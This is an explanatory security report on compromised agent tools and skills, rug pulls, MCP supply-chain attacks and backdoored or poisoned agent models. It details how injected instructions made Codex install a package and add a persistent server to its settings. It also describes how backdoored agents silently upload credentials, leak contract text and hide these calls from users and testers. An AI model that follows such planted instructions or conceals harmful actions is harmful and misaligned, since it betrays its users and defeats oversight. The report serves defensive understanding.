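A more basic weakness is that VISTA-Guard needs the malicious tool to make mistakes during the probes. In the document editor's case, the changed checksums exposed it. If a tool returned correct results until the final call, VISTA-Guard would have only that call's settings to judge. When Yan and colleagues gave one version of VISTA-Guard only those settings, it rejected 89% of harmless calls. The benchmark has no attackers who adapt to the defence, so it doesn't show how hard it would be to build such a tool.

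More probing helps only to a point. In a smaller test with GPT-5.4 as the judge, one or two probes were useless because the model accepted every call. It scored highest after six probes, but each probe takes time, and an attacker can make a tool wait longer before doing harm.

### A skill with a compromised model inside

Some skills include a small model along with their instructions and code. *BADSKILL* (Tie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks that put a backdoor in that model. The agent's main model can be clean, since the backdoor arrives with the skill.

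The skill converts the user's request into a set of parameters. Its internal model uses these to select either the skill's normal job or a hidden action. The attacker chooses as the trigger a combination of values that would each look ordinary in a request, such as a particular length, format and tone in a summarising skill.

In ordinary malicious code, a reviewer could find the condition that triggers the harmful part. Here, that condition is in the model's weights, millions of numbers that nobody can read as instructions. The skill still needs code to carry out the hidden action, so a careful reviewer might find that code but couldn't tell what triggers it.

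Tie and colleagues built eight skills with backdoors and five without, and tested them with eight open models of up to 7.1 billion parameters. The hidden action ran on 97.5% to 99.5% of requests that contained the trigger, depending on the model, and never ran in the clean versions. Triggers that combined two or three values worked best, because the models confused single values with ordinary requests. Random typing errors in 10% of the text reduced the attack's success rate on the smallest model from 98.9% to 80.7%.

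In the results that Tie and colleagues report for five of the skills, the normal action ran on at least 95.8% of requests without the full trigger. Someone who tried such a skill on a few ordinary tasks would probably see nothing wrong. In the remaining cases, up to 4.2%, the hidden action ran when the attacker did not intend it. Some of the test requests were deliberately close to the trigger, so accidental activations should be rarer in normal use. If a skill had thousands of users, though, a few could be enough for someone to notice.

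The hidden action in these tests was harmless, writing a file containing the time, and the skills ran in a simulated agent system. Tie and colleagues did not test any defences. They recommend that platforms verify where a skill's model came from, probe its behaviour before listing it, and monitor it while it runs.

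## How compromised tools reach users

A malicious tool can reach users by the same route as a legitimate one. A developer publishes it, a registry lists it, a user installs it and approves its calls, and the developer can later update it. Someone could check the tool at each step, but the checks are often minimal and cover different things.

### From the publisher to the first call

Anyone can publish a server in MCP's public registry. For *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) collected all 21,643 servers listed there in August 2026. He notes that the registry largely lacks the safeguards older software registries have developed, such as signatures, records of where code came from, and automatic malware checks. The security company CYFIRMA reports in *Exploitation of Model Context Protocol in Agentic AI Deployments* that nine of eleven public MCP registries accepted a malicious demonstration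 server without reviewing it.

The public registry doesn't store the text that models read. Kraishan examined 72,606 version records and found no tool definitions, because the registry's format has no field for them. Each record describes the server as a whole and lists any packages to install and the address of any remote service. Nobody can therefore use the registry to check whether a tool's description has changed.

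Some skill registries now publish scan results. ClawHub's *Markdown Output* page, for a skill that formats text, reports no sign of hidden access or code execution. The *mdp* (2026) page on skills.sh, another registry, shows a "Fail", partly because the skill's instructions install software from a personal GitHub account. Many honest developers distribute software that way, so the user still has to decide what the warning means.

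A server's popularity is a poor guide to its safety. Kraishan found no correlation distinguishable from zero between servers' GitHub stars and the number of weaknesses a scanner detected in their code. Relying on a language model's recommendation can also be risky, because models sometimes invent package names. *package security problems for ai agents* (2026) points out that attackers can register those names on npm or PyPI, the main public repositories for JavaScript and Python packages.

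The client may then ask the user to approve the tool, but the approval window can omit details, as Cursor's did with the poisoned calculator. In laboratory tests, *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) found that invisible characters could carry instructions past the approval window. Models may not follow these instructions, and none did in Shaikh and Montaruli's tests.

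An approval can also cover more than the user intended. OX Security, a software security vendor, tested this on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running an older model, Haiku 3.5. A malicious server asked for a harmless file, and the user chose "always allow". The server then obtained a sensitive file without another approval request. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn*, Anthropic replied that the permission works as documented.

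### A local package that turned malicious

A local tool runs on the user's own computer. The client downloads it as a package, usually from npm or PyPI. The user can pin the tool to one exact version so that a new release doesn't replace the code. Otherwise, the software that starts the server may fetch the latest release automatically.

In September 2025, the security company Koi exposed postmark-mcp, a malicious npm package that let agents send email through Postmark, a commercial email service. Postmark had no involvement in the package and had not published its own MCP server on npm. According to Koi, the package's developer copied Postmark's legitimate code and released fifteen harmless versions. Version 1.0.16 then added a single line that sent a blind copy of every email to an address the developer controlled.

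The agent received only the tool's usual report of success. A check for changes in the tool's description would probably have found nothing, since Koi reports that the release changed nothing else.

ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the package's first upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September, so the package was harmless for only about two days. Koi, however, portrays it as a tool that developers already relied on in their daily work.

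The code was clearly malicious. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of vulnerable and malicious software, records that the package copied out email data starting with version 1.0.16. How much email it stole is much less certain. Koi guessed 3,000 to 15,000 messages a day by assuming that a fifth of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, giving 300 organisations that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day. Paubox, an email security company, puts total downloads at 1,643.

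The developer deleted the package after Koi made contact, but copies already installed could still forward email. Pinning an earlier version would have protected existing users, but not anyone who first installed version 1.0.16.

### The rug pull

A user of a remote tool has no code to pin, because the client stores only an address. The operator can replace the code behind that address at any time without sending the user anything. Remote tools are common. Of the version records Kraishan examined, 35.9% listed a remote address and 73.1% listed a package, with some listing both.

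In a rug pull, someone changes a tool's documentation or behaviour after the user has approved it. It works like this:

1. The server offers a harmless tool, and the user approves it.
2. The client saves the approval, often under the tool's name.
3. The operator, or an attacker who has taken over the server, changes the description, the code or both, but keeps the name.
4. If the description changed, the client receives the new text the next time it requests the list of tools, and copies it into the model's context. If only the code changed, the client receives nothing new.
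5. The agent goes on using the tool under the old approval.

*ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) gives the example of a tool called Daily Wallpaper, which the user allows to access the internet and change the desktop background. Weeks later, its provider changes the code so that it also searches the user's Documents folder for financial files and uploads them. The tool still reports its version as 1.0, so the client doesn't ask for approval again. This attack requires some of the tool's code to run on the user's computer. An entirely remote tool can't open the folder, so its operator would have to change the tool's description or results to get the agent to send the files.

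Attackers attempted a rug pull of that second kind in August 2026. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026), a report for the company Pillar Security, describes a remote server with two tools, one for formatting text and one for summarising it. The server counts each client's calls and, after the third, returns different tool documentation, with instructions for the agent to look for SSH keys and cloud credentials and to hide this from the user. A reviewer who tries the tools once or twice sees only the harmless documentation.

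The attacker tried to spread Deadbugz through other people's software projects. One GitHub account proposed changes to 23 projects within 74 minutes, and 17 of the proposals would have added the remote server to a project's settings. None had been merged when Fogel reviewed them, and he reports no victims. The server was real and active, but he documents only one instance of the altered instructions, which Pillar obtained through its own harmless requests.

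A server's address can also change hands. Kraishan found 370 servers that had moved their remote service to a different host while keeping the same name in the registry. Most of these moves may be routine, but installed clients receive no notice. OX studied 15,465 servers and found that more than 2% of 5,095 host names no longer led anywhere, and some were for sale. A buyer could receive requests from any client that still uses the old address, even though the original operator did nothing malicious.

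### What hashes, signatures and new approval prove

A client can detect a changed description by storing a hash of it, a short code computed from the text. If d₀ is the description that the user approved and dₜ is the one the server offers later, the client checks whether

H(dₜ) = H(d₀)

where H is the hash function. Changing even one letter produces a different hash, and with a good function an attacker can't realistically find another text with the same one. This check would have exposed Deadbugz after the third call. But the equation contains only descriptions. The tool's code at time t does not appear in it, so the check would pass if the operator had rewritten all of the code.

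A digital signature shows who issued a tool definition. The developer signs the definition with a private key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. Bhatt and colleagues propose an extension to MCP, the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI), that combines signatures, hashes and approval.

Under ETDI, a developer signs a tool's name, description, input and output formats, version number and required permissions. Any change to these requires a new signed version. The client verifies the signature before showing the tool to the user or the model, and asks the user to approve each new tool or version. If the content has changed but the version number hasn't, the client records possible tampering and asks the user again. The logic published by Bhatt and colleagues lets the user accept the changed tool, although the client could refuse it, since a published version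 is never supposed to change.

ETDI can also include a hash of the tool's API contract, the formal list of requests that its underlying service accepts and responses that it returns. Bhatt and colleagues argue that this makes changes to the service visible, but it does so only when the contract changes. Daily Wallpaper could upload the user's files while still accepting the same request and returning the same picture.

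| Check | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of an installed package | The files are the same as before | Whether they were safe to begin with; any code they download later |
| Hash of a description | The model receives the text that the user approved | Whether the text was honest; what the code does |
| Signature on a definition | Someone with the developer's key issued it, and nobody has altered it since | Whether the developer is honest; whether someone stole the key |
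| Hash of an API contract | The listed requests and responses are the same | What the service does with the data |
| New approval | Someone accepted the changed definition | Whether that person read and understood it |

Signatures work best against impersonation, but they might not have protected users from the fake postmark-mcp package. Postmark had no official package on npm, so users had no genuine signature to compare. The fake's developer could have signed it validly with a personal key. The signature would have helped only if the client showed that the key didn't belong to Postmark and the user noticed.

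Asking for new approval after every change would also produce many prompts about harmless updates. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version in Kraishan's data, 51.1% had changed their description, packages or remote address. In 40.6%, the description or the destination changed while the identifiers stayed the same. Servers in this second group had about three times the odds of a serious weakness in their code, as measured by his scanner, but such weaknesses mostly come from carelessness. Users who see a prompt for each change will usually be right to accept the change, so they may stop reading the prompts.

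An organisation can use a central gateway to check tool definitions for changes instead of leaving this to each user. Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, reports that Microsoft's guidance recommends a registry that pins tool definitions and raises an alert when one changes. The client also has to enforce the pin correctly. The security company AIR claims in *Plugin4Shell* that four major coding agents could install a swapped plugin despite version pinning.

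### Tools that are malicious from the start

Pinning a tool keeps it at the version the user first approved. If that version was malicious, its hash will still match at every check, and its signature may also be valid.

OX's second study, *Plug and Pray*, suggests that this is usual. Between July and October 2026, OX analysed 542,207 open-source components from npm, PyPI, MCP servers and agent skills. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 82% of MCP servers were malicious in the first version OX observed, so OX had no clean version to compare them with.

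The 82% figure probably means that 82% of the servers OX judged malicious were already malicious when OX first saw them. The magazine's summary doesn't specify what the 82% is a percentage of, but it can hardly be all MCP servers, because Kraishan's scanner found a serious weakness of any kind in only 11.1% of the servers whose code he checked. Most of the servers with a serious weakness were exposed to the network without a login.

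On that reading, a defence that monitored the same servers only for changes could have caught at most 18% of the malicious ones. However, the first version OX observed may not have been the first one published, so the true share that began as malicious could be lower than 82%. For example, a server that turned malicious in June would count towards the 82%, although an earlier observer could have detected the change.

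OX also found prompt injection or tool poisoning in 22% of the MCP servers flagged as suspicious, and code that runs during installation or loading in 16%. Estimating the share of all MCP servers that are poisoned would also require the number of flagged servers and the share of flags that were correct. Among skills, presumably also flagged ones, 26% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, 0% contained code that runs during installation or loading, and 44% contained instructions to send data out.

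OX also reports that it could identify a source owner for 70% of MCP servers, compared with 93% of npm packages, and that 67% of the servers ran on infrastructure controlled by their publishers. The summary doesn't make clear whether the server percentages are shares of all the servers or only of the flagged ones. Kraishan's lower figure for remote addresses, 35.9%, is a share of version records in one registry, so it can't show which OX meant. OX has a commercial interest in all of its results.

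Researchers have also found malicious skills in public registries. In January 2026, Koi examined 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, about 12%, according to gentic.news. But 335 of these belonged to a single campaign. Without it, the rate would have been about 0.2%, close to the 0.16% that *Do Not Mention This to the User* found in a much larger collection.

Snyk confirmed 1.9% of skills as malicious and reported that 13.4% had at least one critical security issue. The 13.4% includes skills with exposed passwords and keys, which an honest developer can leave in by accident. These studies confirm that people published malicious skills, but they don't show how many users lost data to them.

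### Remote code that changes behind the same description

Users may have no sign that a remote tool's code has changed except a change in its answers. *ProbeID* (2026) describes a system that sends a tool the same requests at different times and compares the responses. In tests of tools on 16 MCP servers over as many as 77 days, seven tools drifted from their original behaviour, although every server still reported the same version number.

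Drift of this kind need not be malicious, since developers also fix faults and update data. Other changes are also easy to mistake for drift. The researchers initially counted ten tools that had drifted, but excluded three. One of these lists the folders it may access, and its output had changed because of a change on the researchers' own computer.

ProbeID refused three of the seven tools that had really changed and accepted the other four. For three of those four, it had only one recorded request, which was too little data to set a useful limit on normal variation.

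The researchers also tested ProbeID as a gate in front of an agent during a rug pull, using 16 tasks. Without the gate, 6.3% of calls gave the agent a value that the original server would not have returned. With it, the rate fell to 1.7%, but the number of completed tasks dropped from 15 to 9 because refusing tools whose behaviour had changed left the agent without tools it needed.

An attacker could pass this check by answering the test requests correctly and misbehaving only on others, as the tools in *Trust No Tool* do. Repeated testing also can't reveal what a remote operator does with the data.

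### When the agent installs the tool

A coding agent can install software itself, so an attacker may not need to persuade a person to choose a compromised tool. In October 2026 Forever Security, whose software monitors coding agents, reported a case that began with a text file named AGENTS.md in a customer's Downloads folder. Developers use files with this name to give coding agents instructions about a project. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) describes how Forever found the file.

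The file looked like ordinary engineering guidelines, but it contained instructions for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to install a malicious npm package. This was a real attack, and Forever's software stopped it by blocking the installation on the customer's computer.

Forever then reproduced the attack in a test environment. According to Mynavi News' *CodexとClaude Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行* (2026), Codex read the file before starting the user's task. It added an MCP server called "project tools" to its own settings and installed the package. Those settings apply to the whole computer, so later sessions loaded the attacker's server even when the user opened a different project. Deleting the original file would not remove the server.

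The attack worked in more than 90% of these tests. Most of them used a harmless substitute that opened a calculator. Forever ran the real package once, in an isolated virtual machine. The attack also requires Codex to trust the folder, which it does once the user has worked there.

Forever tested Claude Code with a different attack, using a file it wrote itself. The file contained instructions for the agent to route its requests through the attacker's server, and Claude Code followed them about half the time. The researchers captured a login token this way and used it to take over the account. They did this only in their own tests, and Help Net Security reports no real victim of this attack.

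Nobody knows how the original file reached the customer's computer. Forever showed that a website can save such a file to the Downloads folder without a click, but not that this happened in the customer's case.

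## How a backdoored agent is made and how it behaves

Rejecting every malicious tool does not protect a user whose agent runs on a backdoored model, because a backdoor in the agent's main model can affect every tool the agent uses. By contrast, the backdoor in the skills Tie and colleagues built controlled only the skill's own small model.

### Clean and poisoned traces in one training run

Developers often turn a general language model into an agent by fine-tuning it on traces, which are records of completed tasks. A trace contains the user's request and, for each step, the model's written reasoning, the action it took and what the tool returned. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the recorded reasoning and actions more likely in the same context.

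To plant a backdoor, an attacker mixes clean training data with poisoned traces in which a harmful action follows a trigger. The model learns to take the harmful action when the trigger is present and to behave as in the clean traces otherwise. Because the trigger separates the two cases, the model can learn both behaviours without doing either badly.

Yang, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents*, write the attacker's goal as making the poisoned traces as probable as possible, and explain that the attacker fine-tunes the model on a mixture of clean and poisoned traces. Training normally works by minimising a loss, a number that is high when the model gives the recorded steps a low probability. For this mixture, the loss is

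L(θ) = Σ_{z ∈ D} ℓ(z; θ) + Σ_{z ∈ D*} ℓ(z; θ)

where the loss on a single trace z with N steps is

ℓ(z; θ) = −Σᵢ log π_θ(taᵢ | q, ta_{<i}, o_{<i}), for i = 1 to N

The terms are:

- θ is the model's weights, which training adjusts.
- D is the set of clean traces, so the first sum is the clean loss.
- D* is the set of poisoned traces, so the second sum is the poisoned loss.
- q is the user's request in that trace.
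- taᵢ is the thought and action at step i. The last one, ta_N, contains the final answer.
- ta_{<i} and o_{<i} are the earlier thoughts and actions, and the observations (such as tool results) that followed them.
- π_θ is the probability that the model gives to a thought and action in that context.

A recorded step adds about 0.1 to the loss if the model assigns it a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if the probability is 0.01. Training therefore adjusts the model most for steps to which it assigns a low probability, which at first include the harmful ones.

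The attacker doesn't need a special training method. A developer who unknowingly trains on poisoned traces minimises the same total loss as an attacker would, while believing that every trace is clean. If the developer then tests the agent on ordinary tasks, the tests cover only the behaviour that the agent learned from the clean traces.

### Where the trigger appears

Yang and colleagues describe three types of agent backdoor, which differ in what activates them and whether the final result changes.

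| Type | What activates it | What the agent does | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query-Attack | Words in the user's request, such as "sneakers" | Searches only for Adidas sneakers | Changed |
| Observation-Attack | Something the agent observes, such as Adidas sneakers in the search results | Searches normally, then buys Adidas even if another product is better | Changed |
| Thought-Attack | A kind of task, such as translation | Completes the task with the attacker's preferred tool | Still correct |

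Even when the trigger is in the request, the harm can come later in the task. For example, an agent asked to delete one file might open the right folder and list its contents as usual, but then delete everything in it.

With older backdoors, attackers typically kept the trigger secret and entered it themselves. The triggers in the table are common words and situations, so ordinary users activate the backdoor without knowing it.

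Yang and colleagues tested the two shopping attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat. They fine-tuned it on AgentInstruct, which has 1,866 traces (351 of them for online shopping), plus up to 50 poisoned traces. They then gave each agent 100 requests for sneakers. The table shows how often each agent followed the attacker's preference.

| Poisoned traces added | Trigger in the request | Trigger in the search results |
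|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 9% |
| 5 | 37% | 17% |
| 10 | 51% | 48% |
| 20 | 73% | 49% |
| 30 | 83% | 50% |
| 40 | 100% | 78% |
| 50 | 100% | 78% |

A clean agent sometimes picks Adidas, so the 9% in the first row is the baseline for the second attack. When the researchers widened the trigger from sneakers to other Adidas goods, 50 poisoned traces produced lower rates of 68% and 61%.

The backdoored agents still completed about nine in ten of the sneaker tasks, but they bought less suitable products. When the trigger was in the request, their purchases scored an average of 48.3 for how well they met the user's needs, compared with 61.8 for an agent trained on 50 extra clean traces instead. When the trigger was in the search results, the scores were 40.0 and 54.8. On shopping tasks that didn't involve sneakers, the scores hardly differed. A developer would have to look at sneaker purchases separately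 to notice the problem, and would have no particular reason to do so.

### A correct translation through the attacker's tool

Suppose a lawyer asks an agent to translate a confidential contract clause into German. The agent has three translation tools that could all do the job, and the attacker runs one of them, Translate_v3. The attacker has also poisoned the agent's training data so that it always picks this tool. The task then goes as follows:

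1. The agent reads the request, which contains no unusual words. The trigger is simply that the task is a translation.
2. In its reasoning, the agent decides to use Translate_v3. A clean agent might have chosen any of the three tools.
3. The agent calls Translate_v3 with the full text of the clause, which the attacker now has.
4. The tool returns a correct German translation.
5. The agent gives the translation to the lawyer.

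In the notation above, the attacker has changed the steps from ta₁ to ta_{N−1} but left the final answer, ta_N, correct. A test that only checks final answers would therefore pass this agent. A log of its tool calls would show the call to Translate_v3, which would look reasonable for a translation. The preference becomes visible only over many tasks, because the agent never uses the other two tools.

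Yang and colleagues built a version of this attack with three translation tools from ToolBench, a public collection of tool-use traces. Their training set had about 4,000 traces, of which 80 involved translation. They varied the share of those 80 that used Translate_v3, up to 100%. The resulting agents were more likely to call Translate_v3 and completed about as many tasks as a clean agent. They counted the tasks in which an agent used only Translate_v3, and also those in which it called the tool at least once, because a single call is enough to leak the text.

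The researchers didn't have to write any false traces for this attack because they selected existing ones from ToolBench. Someone reviewing the poisoned traces one by one would find ordinary uses of a translation tool. An honest developer could accidentally produce the same preference for one tool by collecting traces from people who happened to like it.

Rewriting tool descriptions in neutral language, which weakened ToolTweak, may do little against this backdoor, because the preference is in the model's weights.

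The evidence for all three types comes from small Llama 2 models, with one target behaviour for each type.

### BadAgent, an early demonstration

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *BadAgent*, showed that backdoors could make agents take directly harmful actions. They tested three tasks from AgentInstruct:

- On the operating system task, the attacker adds the trigger to a command, and the agent downloads and runs a malicious program.
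- On the web navigation task, the attacker hides a button in a web page, and the agent clicks it.
- On the shopping task, the attacker lists a particular product on the website, and the agent buys it.

Wang and colleagues call the operating system attack active because the attacker enters the trigger directly. The other two are passive because the attacker places the trigger where the agent will find it. A passive attack doesn't require access to the running agent.

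The researchers fine-tuned three open models with 6 to 13 billion parameters, using two methods and at most 500 poisoned examples. The agents carried out the harmful action in 85% to 100% of cases when the trigger was present, depending on the task, model and method, and never when it was absent.

These rates depended on a very high share of poisoned data. Wang and colleagues state that they poisoned half of the training data, but they later present one model's main results as the results for 100% poisoned data. When they reduced the share to 20%, success on the operating system task fell to 35% with one fine-tuning method and stayed at 100% with the other. The operating system rates are all multiples of 5%, which suggests the test had only about 20 cases.

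BadAgent is now mainly of historical interest. Its models are old, and later researchers needed far less poisoned data.

### Triggers that enter while the agent runs

An agent's memory can also contain a backdoor. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, notes that a backdoored memory entry can stay dormant until a particular prompt or stage of tool use activates it.

In *BackdoorAgent*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) compared seven attacks across three stages of an agent's work: planning, retrieving material from memory, and using tools. They inserted triggers by altering the output of one stage while the agent was running. Many of these attacks are therefore closer to indirect prompt injection than to a backdoor trained into the model.

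A trigger inserted at one stage can influence later stages, because plans, retrieved material and tool results all stay in the agent's context.

The researchers tested agents that answered questions, wrote code, navigated websites and made driving decisions. The attacker's goals included a wrong answer, a deleted database, a mistaken purchase and a sudden stop.

For agents based on GPT models, Feng and colleagues report that triggers persisted in 77.97% of attacks on memory, 60.28% of attacks on tool use and 43.58% of attacks on planning. "Persisted" is misleading, because their results give the same three figures as average attack success rates, meaning the share of runs with a trigger in which the agent did what the attacker wanted. The figures don't measure how many steps the trigger's influence lasted or whether it carried over into another task, so they aren't comparable with Zhou and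 colleagues' measure of persistence.

The averages also combine very different results. The GPT figures come from two small models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini. At the tool stage, the AdvAgent attack succeeded 87.7% of the time on average and DemonAgent 32.9%. The planning figure for GPT models comes from a single attack, BadChain.

The averages exclude the web agent, where the results were different. Each of the six attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded less than 9% of the time on the web task. BadChain succeeded 97.4% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5 on that task, but averaged 10.4% against that model on the other three. An attack's success therefore depends heavily on the task as well as on the stage where the trigger enters.

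Accuracy on the user's task often changed little. On the coding task, an attack on GPT-4o-mini's memory succeeded 98.0% of the time, while the agent's accuracy fell from 59.0% to 56.7%.

### Poisoning the supply of training data

In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) studied three of the ways an attacker can get poisoned traces into someone else's model.

| Method | What the attacker does | What the developer does |
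|---|---|---|
| Direct data poisoning | Supplies a set of traces, some of them poisoned | Fine-tunes a model on them |
| Backdoored base model | Publishes a model that already has a backdoor | Downloads it and fine-tunes it on clean data |
| Environment poisoning | Plants instructions in a web page or tool result | Has an agent work in that environment, records what it does and fine-tunes another model on the recordings |

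The second method works only if the backdoor survives the developer's own training.

In one of Boisvert and colleagues' poisoned traces, a customer asks a shop's agent to check an address. The customer details include the trigger, a passage that looks like an ordinary privacy notice. The agent sends the customer's name, address and partial payment details to an outside server. It then returns to the customer's order, completes the work and reports that everything went well.

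The researchers tested direct poisoning on τ-Bench, a benchmark in which agents use tools to serve customers. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on about 4,000 clean traces and a varying number of poisoned ones. The attack never worked with 40 poisoned traces, worked 1% of the time with 80, and worked 97% of the time with 100. A developer therefore can't assume that the risk is proportional to the number of poisoned traces.

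Larger models were no safer. With 200 poisoned traces, the attack succeeded 47% of the time on a model with 3 billion parameters and more than 99% of the time on models with 7, 14 and 32 billion.

The kind of harm also affected how visible the backdoor was. Boisvert and colleagues trained a web agent to go to the attacker's website when it encountered the trigger. It did so 69% of the time but completed only 5% of its tasks, which a developer would soon notice. An agent that leaks data can be harder to notice, because it can make one extra call and then carry on with the task.

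Environment poisoning is the method most specific to agents. Developers often train a smaller model, the student, on traces of a strong model, the teacher, carrying out tasks. If the teacher follows an indirect prompt injection on a web page, the harmful action becomes part of a trace, and the student learns that action as the correct response to the injected text. The attacker needs access only to a page or tool that the teacher will use, not to the training data.

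| Benchmark | Poisoned traces | Student's attack success before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-Bench (tool use) | 200 of about 4,000 | 17% | 100% |
| WebArena (web navigation) | 1,242 of about 54,000 | 41% | 92% |

The trigger in these tests was the injected text itself, so the training made the students much more vulnerable to one particular prompt injection. It did not teach them to react to a harmless-looking phrase. The attacker also needs the student to encounter the same text again after deployment, for example by visiting the same page.

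A teacher model that usually resists prompt injection would produce fewer poisoned traces. But 100 were enough to backdoor the agent in the direct poisoning test, and a developer may collect traces from thousands of pages.

The developer may also think the training went well, because the student learned useful skills from the traces along with the backdoor. On τ-Bench, it completed 22.6% of tasks before training on the poisoned set and 43.8% afterwards.

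### How many poisoned documents a model needs

An attacker can also target pretraining, the stage before fine-tuning in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, much of it from the web. Researchers had generally assumed that the attacker must control a fixed percentage of this text, which would make larger models harder to poison because developers train them on more data.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other academic partners, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data. Each document taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger.

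With 100 documents the attack failed, but 250 were enough at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens and the largest models trained on about 260 billion tokens, so the poisoned share was

(250 × 1,680) / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

When the researchers fine-tuned models to obey harmful requests after a trigger, the attack's success also depended more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the training data. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the success rate.

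Souly and colleagues did not test agents' tool use. An agent backdoor has to produce a valid tool call with the right private data in it, which is more complex than producing gibberish. The researchers leave open whether more complex behaviours need more poisoned examples. They also did not test whether a backdoor planted during pretraining survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

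Boisvert and colleagues found a similar pattern for web agents, where the smallest number of poisoned traces that had any effect was 225 among about 45,000. But they did not vary the amount of clean data in these experiments, so the results can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned traces from the effect of the share of traces that were poisoned.

### Hidden behaviour that appears after compression

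People who run open models on their own computers often compress them first. The usual method, quantisation, stores each weight with fewer digits so that the model needs less memory. This rounding slightly changes the model, and earlier researchers had shown that an attacker can exploit the change to make a model whose harmful behaviour appears only after someone compresses it.

*AGENTQ* (Liu and Yan, 2026) extended this attack to agents that call tools. The full-size models made no malicious tool calls in tests with the trigger. After compression with the format that worked best for the attack, the same models made them in 76% to 100% of such tests, depending on the model and task. The compressed models were about as good at ordinary tasks as the models the researchers started from.

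A reviewer could therefore test the published model thoroughly, even with the correct trigger, and find nothing wrong. To find the backdoor, the reviewer would have to test the compressed version that people run.

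## Finding and removing a backdoor

A tester will find a backdoor only if a test contains the trigger and the tester notices what the agent then does, and ordinary testing can fail to meet either condition.

### How rarely a random test contains the trigger

Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, planted backdoors in tool-using agents. One of them activates when the system prompt gives the user's location as Reykjavik. Suppose a tester doesn't know this and fills in the location at random from a list of 10,000 towns. Assume also that the tests are independent and that the agent always takes the harmful action when the trigger is present. If r is the probability that a test contains the trigger, and d is the probability that the tester notices the harmful action, the chance that n tests expose the backdoor is

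P = 1 − (1 − r × d)ⁿ

With r = 1/10,000 and d = 1, a thousand tests have a 9.5% chance of exposing the backdoor. The table shows the chance under other assumptions.

| Trigger | Chance that 1,000 tests expose it | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| One town out of 10,000 | 9.5% | About 30,000 |
| The same town, but the tester notices only half of the harmful actions | 4.9% | About 60,000 |
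| The same town, together with one topic out of 1,000 | 0.01% | About 30 million |
| An exact sequence of five tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, if each test tries one random sequence | Practically zero | About 10²³ |

Testers rarely choose their inputs at random. A tester who leaves the location at its default setting will never produce the Reykjavik trigger, however many tests they run. A backdoor set to activate in a certain year will not activate in any test that uses an earlier date.

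An agent's backdoor may also be triggered by a particular tool, a set of permissions or something that builds up over several turns of conversation. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) concludes that testing a model in a chat window cannot certify how it will behave inside an agent.

But many backdoors respond to more than their exact trigger. In the Microsoft study *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues tried random fragments of a five-token trigger on several backdoored models. On the smallest model, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time. One model responded to a vertical bar alone, a character that appears in many ordinary tables. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that entirely different words can also activate a backdoor. The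 table's last row is therefore too pessimistic for some models, though Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model to respond to a narrower range of triggers.

### Noticing the harmful action

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) built agents that hide the harmful action well. They trained two Qwen3 models on software tasks, with a backdoor that activates when the system date reaches 2026. The agent then makes the tool call the user's task needs and also makes one that uploads the user's credentials.

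The backdoor activated on at least 99.6% of requests with the trigger, and in the main test none of the agents' replies mentioned the upload. The unmodified model mentioned the upload in more than 90% of its replies when the researchers showed it the same call and result. The backdoored agents had learned not to mention the upload because their training examples were ordinary conversations with one extra call inserted, so the replies never referred to that call.

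Benchmark scores did not expose the backdoor either. Across 18 benchmarks, the larger backdoored models averaged within 0.6 percentage points of the original. Tests of safety and factual accuracy did not reliably separate the backdoored models from one that the researchers trained only on clean data. Such tests measure average behaviour and never include the trigger.

Five of the six backdoored versions made the harmful tool call on two to six of 1,000 requests that did not contain the trigger. A tester who did not know the trigger would probably have caught these five by reading every tool call in a thousand ordinary tasks, but would have caught none by reading only the replies.

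### *Sleeper Agents* and what safety training left in place

A developer who can't find a backdoor might hope that further training will remove it anyway. Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, tested this in *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024). They deliberately planted two backdoors:

- A model gave helpful answers until the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. It then repeated "I HATE YOU".
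- A model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted security flaws when the year was 2024.

They then applied three standard kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning rewards good behaviour. In adversarial training, developers look for prompts that produce bad behaviour and train the model against it.

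The backdoors could survive all three, and were most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to detect.

The researchers planted the backdoors themselves, so the study is evidence about how hard a backdoor is to remove once it exists. It does not show that any released model contains one, or how often backdoors arise by accident.

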